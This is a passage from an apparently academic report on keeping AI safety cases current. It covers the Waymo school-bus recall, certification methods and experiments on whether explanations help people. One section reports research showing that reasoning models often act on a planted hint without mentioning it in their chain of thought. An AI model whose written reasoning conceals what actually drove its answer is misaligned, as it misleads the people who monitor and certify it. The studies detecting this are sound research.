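The pressure to keep safety arguments current is greatest in defence. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, note that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the onboard software and AI models must change within days or hours. They recommend continuous assurance but don't expect the first demonstrations of incremental certification until between 2027 and 2029. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want engineers to keep versions of the written assumptions about each learned component and revise them along with the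 model, its training data and the evidence from service. They too list certification across the life cycle as an open research problem.

### One claim and one update

Suppose a robotaxi company operates in a city where drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The company's safety case includes the claim that its cars pass fewer than one in 10,000 buses showing these signals. Two narrower claims support it, that a car detects the signals in time to stop and that it then stays stopped until the signals are off.

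The argument assumes that every school bus in the city has one of the 12 arrangements of lights and arms in the company's catalogue. Staff who review recordings look for buses with any other arrangement. The number they find is the indicator for this assumption, and one is enough to show that it is false.

The company also needs an indicator for the main claim. If the fleet meets 2,000 signalling buses a week, cars that only just exceeded the limit would pass an average of 0.2 a week. They would pass two or more in only about 2% of weeks, so two passes in one week are good grounds for doubting the claim.

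Now the company retrains its detection network to recognise cyclists better at night. Engineers go through the evidence for the old version:

| Evidence | After the update | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| School districts' lists of their buses | Stands | Nothing, unless a district buys new buses |
| Braking tests on a closed track | Stands | Nothing, because the brakes and their control program are the same |
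| Detection score on 6,000 recorded buses | Lapses | Run the new network on those recordings and on others that the developers have not used |
| 20,000 simulated approaches | Lapses | Repeat them, because the new network may detect a bus slightly later |
| No passes at 30,000 buses in service | Lapses for the new version | Start a new count, at first with a few cars |

Some weeks later, a reviewer finds a bus with a light arrangement that is not in the catalogue. Nobody has changed the software, but the detection score no longer covers every bus in the city. The company can keep its cars off that bus's routes until it has recorded and tested the new arrangement.

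This method fails if the engineers misjudge what depends on what. Suppose the next update changes only how the car predicts other drivers' movements. An engineer might reasonably but wrongly assume this doesn't affect how the car waits behind a stationary bus, and so keep the old simulation results.

### Methods for building the case

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for making the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Developers work through six stages:

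1. They establish what the whole system needs from the component to be safe.
2. They turn this into requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of missed buses at a given distance.
3. They collect data and justify it as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and record their choices.
5. They verify it with data that the training team has not seen.
6. They integrate it into the system, and check in use that the assumptions from earlier stages hold.

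At each stage of AMLAS, developers fill in a template that connects their evidence to a claim. They return to an earlier stage if something fails, so after an update they can start from the first stage the update affects. Much of the technical work resembles EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS requires developers to explain why each result supports the claim, which gives a reviewer something specific to dispute.

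UL 4600 is an American standard, first issued in 2020, for the safety of whole autonomous products. The developer has to write a safety case, which an independent assessor reviews. The standard has long lists of topics the case must address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of people near the vehicle, but it does not set a pass mark or a number of test miles.

The standard's most useful contribution to maintenance is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that the developer attaches to a particular claim and gives a threshold. An ordinary performance figure, such as average braking force, may vary without anyone having to act. But if an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false as written, and the developer has to repair either the system or the argument. The two bus indicators above work this way. However, the developer chooses the thresholds and can make an indicator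 useless by setting one too high.

The US Defense Department relies more on tests than on a written argument. Its Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a February 2025 guidebook covers testing during development. Under both, testing continues after a system is fielded, because the model, its data and the enemy's behaviour may all change. This departs from the separate test events that *T&E as a Continuum* criticised. Testers still need to decide which old results they can reuse after an update, and a safety case would help them decide.

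### How software reaches a fleet

A robotaxi operator usually tests a new release first in simulation, including on scenes its cars recorded on the road. It then tests the release on a closed track and on public roads with a trained driver in the car. If the results are good, it installs the release on part of the fleet and watches for problems before extending it to the rest. Because the operator owns the cars, it can do all this in days and withdraw a bad release quickly.

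UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs software updates for vehicles in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members. A manufacturer must have a management system for updates, and an authority audits that system and renews its certificate at least every three years. Before each release, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything for which the vehicle has approval and, if so, go back to the authority. The manufacturer must also record which software version each vehicle has, protect updates from tampering, and ensure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

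These rules mostly cover procedure, so a manufacturer could follow them all and still release software that drives worse. The newer UN rules on automated driving systems, which negotiators worked on until 2026, address this gap by requiring a safety case that shows the system is free of unreasonable risk and a safety management system that authorities can audit. After approval, the manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

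The United States does not apply these UN regulations, and no federal authority there approves driving software before release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate after release and require a recall, which for software may be an over-the-air update.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, began releasing new driving software on 20 August 2025, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that the release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An existing feature made cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

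The feature had not caused this before. Waymo had changed one part of the software and lost a correct behaviour in another. Waymo's filing does not list the school-bus tests it ran on the August release, so we cannot tell whether the company skipped the relevant tests or ran ones that were too easy.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own evaluation on 17 October, after a case in Atlanta. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The formal recall followed on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

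Eight weeks from the first event to the last repaired car is fast by the standards of aviation, but the violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix, but that cannot explain the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

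The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found a different failure in the January case. According to the preliminary findings in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

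The November fix could have worked as intended and still not prevented this, because it stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the way but could not correct a wrong answer from a person. In the safety case, Waymo had repaired the support for one narrow claim, but the main claim, that its cars do not pass signalling buses, also depended on the remote assistants. After a repair, a company therefore has to recheck the main claim as well as the part it repaired.

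Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety and the principal author of UL 4600, doubts in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall described the whole problem, even for the earlier events. He says that many videos show cars that never visibly slowed, which does not fit a fault that makes a waiting car move off. The incident count gives his view some support. When NHTSA emailed Waymo about the district's complaints on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the district had documented 19 incidents in Austin alone, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault.

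Koopman calls the incidents "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument", partly because Waymo relies on its record of more than 100 million miles. Its cars drove most of those miles with earlier software, and the August release shows how an update can remove an ability that earlier versions had. This is a sound objection to using the total as evidence for the latest version, but the earlier miles still have some value because the brakes, sensors and much of the software may carry over.

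Waymo argues that its cars are safer overall. It told FOX 7 Austin that they have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, and its safety chief told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that they also outperform people around school buses. Koopman replies that a good average cannot excuse bad behaviour in a situation that any careful driver would handle. He estimates that Austin's roughly 200 Waymo cars had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with nearer 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car, so a fair comparison would count violations per signalling bus encountered. Waymo refers only to "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week, which is too vague to calculate that rate.

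The strongest criticism is that Waymo kept operating during school bus hours while it was unsure of the cause. The Austin school district asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, and it refused. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools made a similar request. Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain, for instance by avoiding bus routes at those hours.

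Waymo has since taken that kind of step for other faults. When its cars drove into standing water in 2026, it tightened their weather limits while it worked on a fix, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). It also restricted motorway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. Withdrawing from city streets for eight hours a day would have cost far more. Even so, after repeated violations Waymo lacked adequate support for its claim about school buses, yet it kept operating as if it had that support.

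NHTSA closed its first evaluation in November 2026 and opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Austin figures to mid-January do not show most incidents happening after the fix, so NHTSA presumably includes later events or other places. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and bus cameras catch only some violations.

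### Safety cases for training AI models

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the same idea to the development of AI models. It calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for the company's most advanced models continues. The model's behaviour changes throughout such a run, so an approval given at the start would soon be out of date.

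The documents would cover the training, the containment of the model, and live monitoring. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw.

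OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also don't cover the use of a model after training. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which wants the training run to finish.

### Who checks the argument

Critics object to safety cases in general because the developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and profits from approval. Supporters reply that nobody else knows the system well enough to write the argument, and that an authority can demand an independent assessor. But if the developer selects and pays the assessor, the assessor also has a reason to favour approval.

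Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, warned in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that even honest reviewers may look mainly for reasons to agree. People who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so she recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe. The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft to a fire over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that this work had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, and that those involved missed them because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

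A dissent report directly addresses this problem, provided its writer has time, access to the data and nothing to fear. Setting thresholds in advance also helps, because even a reviewer who expects good news has to explain why a threshold was passed twice in one week. Neither measure helps much with hazards that nobody has thought of.

There is little evidence on how often safety cases find faults. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources for NASA in 2017 and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They listed seven claimed benefits of safety cases, with evidence for and against each, but the support came largely from experience rather than controlled comparisons. Practitioners do report that writing the argument exposes gaps in it, but their reports don't show how many of those gaps an ordinary hazard analysis would also have exposed. At Waymo, monitoring in service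 found the fault, as did cameras on school buses that the company did not control.

Authorities may also lack the people and the access to check an argument that changes every few weeks. In a May 2025 memo, the defense secretary cut the Pentagon's operational test office to about half its size. More than two weeks after Waymo started installing a fix, NHTSA had to ask the company by email whether it had developed one. NHTSA took another year to open the inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, and by then Waymo could have released many more versions.

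Operators could reduce this burden by sending their indicators to the authority automatically, so that its staff need to read the full argument only when an indicator crosses a threshold or when they do a spot check. The reporting duties in the new UN rules are a step in that direction. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo favours further talks on how recall procedures should work for software that keeps changing. The authority would also need the power to suspend part of a service immediately when an important claim fails. In Austin, the district had the videos and the count of violations, but only Waymo could decide to take its cars off the road during school hours.

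## Whether explanations improve joint decisions and certification

Each of the four positions depends at some point on a person's judgement. A certifier must decide whether a detector's eight missed pictures matter, and a radiologist whether to believe a flag on an X-ray. Many engineers and regulators expect people to judge better if they know why the learned component produced its result. Explanations help developers and certifiers find faults, but experiments give much less support to the idea that they help users notice when a system is wrong.

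### Who needs an explanation

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the information. The developers of the camera-based altitude detector want to know why it misses wet sand, and can spend a month finding out. The certifier wants to know whether it responds to the ground or to something that accompanies low flight, such as the size of the aircraft's shadow. An accident investigator wants to know what the detector did in the last minute of one flight. The pilot has to decide whether to believe an alert, and at a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft reaches the ground 20 seconds after passing 500 feet.

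Developers, certifiers and investigators need what EASA calls "development and post-operation explainability", and they can use a very detailed account of the model's inner workings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need "operational explainability", which is information they can use while working. EASA proposes to assess whether this information is understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of abstraction.

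EASA mainly asks for records to support investigators. Recording should start no later than the system does and capture enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew. On an aircraft, the memory holding these records has to survive a crash. If the model is fixed, investigators could paint the shadow out of the recorded picture, run it through the same detector again, and see whether the output changes. If the model had been learning in operation, they would also need the parameters it had when the picture was recorded.

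EASA points out that an explanation doesn't always increase trust. An explanation that warns the pilot of a malfunction should reduce trust in the system. Researchers who measure an explanation's success by how much users trust the system overlook this.

### One review explained in two ways

Researchers have used beer reviews in experiments on explanations. For example, a program might have to decide whether this review is positive: "Great smell, but thin and not refreshing."

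An inspectable model is one whose calculation a person can follow. Logistic regression is a simple example. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the review, and converts the sum s into a probability that the review is positive:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose training produced weights of +1.5 for "great", −0.9 for "thin", −0.6 for "not", +0.8 for "refreshing" and zero for the other words. The sum is 0.8 and the probability 0.69, so the model wrongly classes the review as positive. The weights show that it added 0.8 for "refreshing" although the writer meant the opposite. No separate explanation is necessary because the weights are the calculation, and an engineer can foresee similar mistakes wherever a reviewer negates a word of praise.

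A neural network can take word order into account, and might correctly put the probability at only 0.20, but nobody can read the reason from its millions of parameters. An attribution method is meant to explain the output by giving each part of the input a share of the credit for it. LIME, a popular method, hides words at random, records the network's output for each altered review, and fits a word-weight model to the results. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it hides only "not" and "refreshing".

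| Words left in the review | Network's probability that it is positive |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 |
| "refreshing" but not "not" | 0.80 |
| "not" but not "refreshing" | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

If all four versions count equally, each word's weight is the average change in probability when it is added. Adding "not" lowers the probability by 0.60 when "refreshing" is present and has no effect when it is absent, so its weight is −0.30. Adding "refreshing" lowers the probability by 0.20 when "not" is present and raises it by 0.40 when it is absent, so its weight is +0.10. LIME would therefore highlight "refreshing" as favourable to the beer, even though deleting the word from the actual review raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.40.

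The explanation is wrong because a sum of word weights cannot express that "not" reverses the word after it. LIME normally gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. If this preference were strong enough, the weight for "refreshing" would become negative, so the colour of a highlight can depend on a setting the user never sees.

### Three views of opaque models

One response is to avoid opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes instead of building inspectable models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same view, argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and criticizes most developers for not trying to build anything else. In the beer example, a developer who sees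 the mistake could give the pair "not refreshing" its own weight. This remedy is harder to apply to photographs because a single pixel means nothing by itself, but Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where inspectable models could replace opaque ones.

Others would keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) accept that such explanations may not replicate the model's exact reasoning. They argue that an approximation can still give clinicians a working understanding of the system, improve the combined accuracy of clinician and system, and help clinicians justify their decisions. They don't consider post-hoc explanation a complete solution.

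A third group would rely on evidence of performance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it worked. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate, reports the argument that accuracy and validation matter more to health professionals than knowing how a system reached its output. It adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a paper by Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who note that the opaque function still makes the decision, while the explanation comes from another function that approximates it. In the beer example, LIME's fitted model gives the review a probability of 0.35, while the network gives it 0.20.

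Some critics call a preference for less accurate but inspectable models a "lethal prejudice", because the extra errors may kill patients. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an inspectable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose clinicians are right 85% of the time alone, an opaque system 94% and an inspectable one 91%. If clinicians always follow the inspectable system, they will be right 91% of the time. If they follow the opaque one in a random half of cases and use their own judgment in the rest, they will be right 89.5% of the time. This is a sound reason to choose the inspectable system for reluctant clinicians, but it may only be temporary if experience or training would persuade them to use the opaque one.

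The case for post-hoc explanation of models is the most open to challenge from evidence, because it holds only if the explanations are accurate enough and people make better decisions when they see them.

### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. An explanation can be unfaithful by including a factor that did not affect the prediction or by omitting one that did.

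Engineers can test an attribution method by deleting the words it highlights and checking whether the output changes as the highlights imply. LIME's account of "refreshing" fails this test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly determined the output. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should then look completely different. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map as before, so an engineer could not use them to find out what the network had learned. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the weaknesses of explanations produced after the fact.

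Language models offer what looks like a more direct explanation, since many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. They often test it with a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question normally.
2. The researchers ask it again, after a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours one of the other answers.
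3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A reader of the other explanations would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

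Researchers disagree about how much this proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a mention proves little, because a model may bring up the hint only when checking an answer it reached another way. The omission is still serious for an engineer, because the professor's opinion was the only thing the researchers had changed.

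Another method is to interfere with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model did not depend on that step. *Lie to Me* concludes from this work that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that it also varies with the difficulty of the task. Three reasoning models from around the start of 2025 were substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models, but the test used only one kind of hint and one set of examination questions.

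Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, convert a model's internal calculations at each step into words and train a classifier on the result to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method works across several datasets and types of model. A certification authority would also need evidence for the classifier, because it is another learned component.

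These findings also matter for AI-drafted requirements. If a language model justifies an alert at 400 feet with a paragraph about typical descent rates, the explanation may be sound engineering but unrelated to how the model produced the figure.

### More agreement or fewer accepted errors

People who see explanations often agree with a system more, which raises accuracy whenever the system is right more often than they are. This benefit is different from catching the system's mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates the two by recording a person's answer before and after the advice. Switching from a right answer to follow wrong advice is over-reliance on the system, while keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is relying too much on oneself. When the person and the system agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

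Explanations can improve people's decisions when the system is right and worsen them when it is wrong, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a system is right in 84 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 92% of its correct outputs and reject 60% of its errors. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct outputs but reject only 45% of the errors. They gain about 2.5 correct decisions on the 84 cases and lose 2.4 on the other 16, so overall accuracy barely changes even though people accept more of the system's errors.

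Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that earlier studies reported better decisions with explanations only where the system alone was more accurate than the person and system together, so leaving the person out would have worked better still. They therefore chose questions on which their system was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

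In the study, 1,626 crowdworkers each judged 50 beer reviews, judged 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people were in each condition. Some had no help, and some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation of that answer, explanations of the two most likely answers, or an "adaptive" explanation that included an argument for the alternative only when confidence was low. LIME and one of the researchers each produced highlights for the reviews, and the researcher also wrote the arguments for the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and earned more for accuracy.

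On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the system's answer and confidence they reached 89%, which was better than either the people or the system alone. With an explanation of the answer they reached 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. No type of explanation significantly improved on confidence alone in any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

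For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the system's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot and became more sceptical of it. The adaptive explanations made people agree with the system less often when it was unsure, but people still had to find the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The researcher's hand-picked highlights did no better than LIME's, so poor highlights cannot be the whole problem.

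*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found a similar pattern. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when people outperformed AI (g = 0.46) and worse when AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

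| Task | People alone | System alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Guessing a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a task well are also better at knowing when to overrule the system. Neither explanations nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference to the results. Explanations may still have an effect, because the experiments differed greatly and helpful kinds of explanation may cancel out harmful ones in the average.

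The same researchers updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

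That finding is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, although it may seem to contradict the earlier one. The gain over people alone would also increase if people agreed more often with a stronger system. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons, and checked only small samples of the agents' work.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

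### Trials with clinicians

Crowdworkers judging beer reviews may not behave like professionals. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar attribution methods appeared in 37 of them. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. The effect on diagnosis was less clear in the more careful studies:

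- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The last step was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that followed the heatmap were wrong.
- Forty-five emergency physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays of real patients. They did not change their diagnoses.
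- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest AI support.
- Ten clinicians went along with 86% of the AI's predictions even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

Only six of the 51 studies tested whether explanations made wrong outputs less dangerous. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues discuss a larger experiment separately because people had drawn its explanations by hand. In that experiment, which involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

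Dermatologists have had better results with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The higher average doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's errors, which matters because wrong advice can do more harm per case than right advice does good. In another experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, correct advice raised accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%.

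Some evidence suggests that explanations can help clinicians doubt a wrong output. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that specialists in genetic syndromes lost more confidence after a wrong prediction if they saw an explanation, but the figures were too uncertain to confirm the effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, this score can rise without any improvement in rejecting incorrect recommendations, and the review also lists the study among three that linked reliance to over-reliance or similar biases.

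The most promising designs make clinicians compare alternatives. In one small study, ten clinicians who saw the evidence both for and against a diagnosis became more accurate and trusted the system more appropriately. In another, showing 16 clinicians similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these designs work because people have to weigh the options instead of looking at a highlighted area. The idea is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues found little benefit from explaining two answers at once, and studies of ten or 16 people are too small to be conclusive.

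### Finding a false cue before approval

Certification is a better use for explanations, because certifiers and developers have time to test what an explanation suggests. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had in fact survived more often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers did not use it with patients because it might have learned the same pattern or other misleading ones that nobody could see.

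An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem, because it would have come from the same hospitals, where asthma patients received the same extra care. A model that relied on the false cue would therefore have scored well. Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the case in 2015 and recommended an inspectable model, in which doctors could find and correct the effect assigned to asthma.

The prediction was correct for patients treated in the usual way, and would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed treatment. Those who rely on performance can therefore argue that a regulator should approve a model only for the use that its tests cover. They are right, but somebody first has to notice that the tests and the intended use differ, and in this case people noticed because they could read the rule.

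The altitude detector could have a similar flaw. If its heatmaps often highlight the aircraft's own shadow, the developers can paint the shadow out of some pictures and collect others under cloud. If the detector then misses low approaches, the developers have found a condition that nobody had thought to list in the operational design domain. The certifier doesn't have to rely on the heatmap, because the evidence comes from the new pictures. If the heatmap was misleading, the developers lose a few days to unnecessary testing.

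Heatmaps without a suspicious highlight, however, are not good evidence that the detector ignores shadows, since the method may have missed the cue, as LIME misrepresented "refreshing". A safety case should therefore use explanations of opaque models to choose further tests, and should not count clean heatmaps as a test passed. With an inspectable model, the certifier can establish that a word has no effect by checking that its weight is zero. EASA lets the applicant choose the method and offers its own list only as examples, because research on these methods is still under way.

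### Deciding in service

A pilot or a radiologist usually cannot run another test before acting, so an explanation is useful to them only if they can compare it with something they know or can see. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch on an X-ray and check whether the tube is really there, but a pilot cannot check the height from a highlighted patch of snow.

A confidence figure takes less time to read than an explanation, and EASA wants systems to be able to provide one. In the beer experiment, showing this figure was enough for people and the system together to do better than either alone. But the figure has to match how often the system is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that their network's did not, so they had to correct the scores before using them. People also learn from experience when to doubt a system, but what they learned may no longer apply after an update changes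 the mistakes it makes.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that regulators who require explanations for clinical AI are wrong to assume that any explanation improves safety. A manufacturer whose safety case counts explanations as a protection against errors should have to demonstrate that protection. It could show trained users outputs known to be wrong or correct, with and without explanations, and report separately how many wrong outputs they reject and how many correct ones they accept. Suppose users reject 40% of wrong outputs without explanations and the manufacturer claims they reject 50% with them. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference, the manufacturer would need nearly 400 independent judgements of wrong outputs in each condition.

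## Whether people can predict a system that changes

A radiologist who has used the feeding-tube software for months might notice that it performs poorly on images of very large patients, and check those more carefully. An update can raise the software's average score and still make her decisions worse, because she no longer knows which outputs to check.

### What joint work requires

Teamwork researchers found long ago that people can't coordinate with a partner they can't predict. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four basic requirements for joint activity. Participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions). Road users have an unspoken agreement of this kind. A driver rushing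 someone to hospital may break the usual rules, but turns on the hazard lights to warn other drivers to expect something unusual.

Members of skilled teams learn to predict one another by working together for a long time. Organisations with high staff turnover lack that experience, so they rely on explicit procedures. Users of a component that changes every month are in much the same position as staff who get a new colleague every month.

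Automation can also surprise people when it doesn't show them what it is doing. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft whose wings ice up unevenly. The automation compensates for the uneven lift but doesn't reveal this to the crew until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew may then take over too late, or be unprepared for the disturbance.

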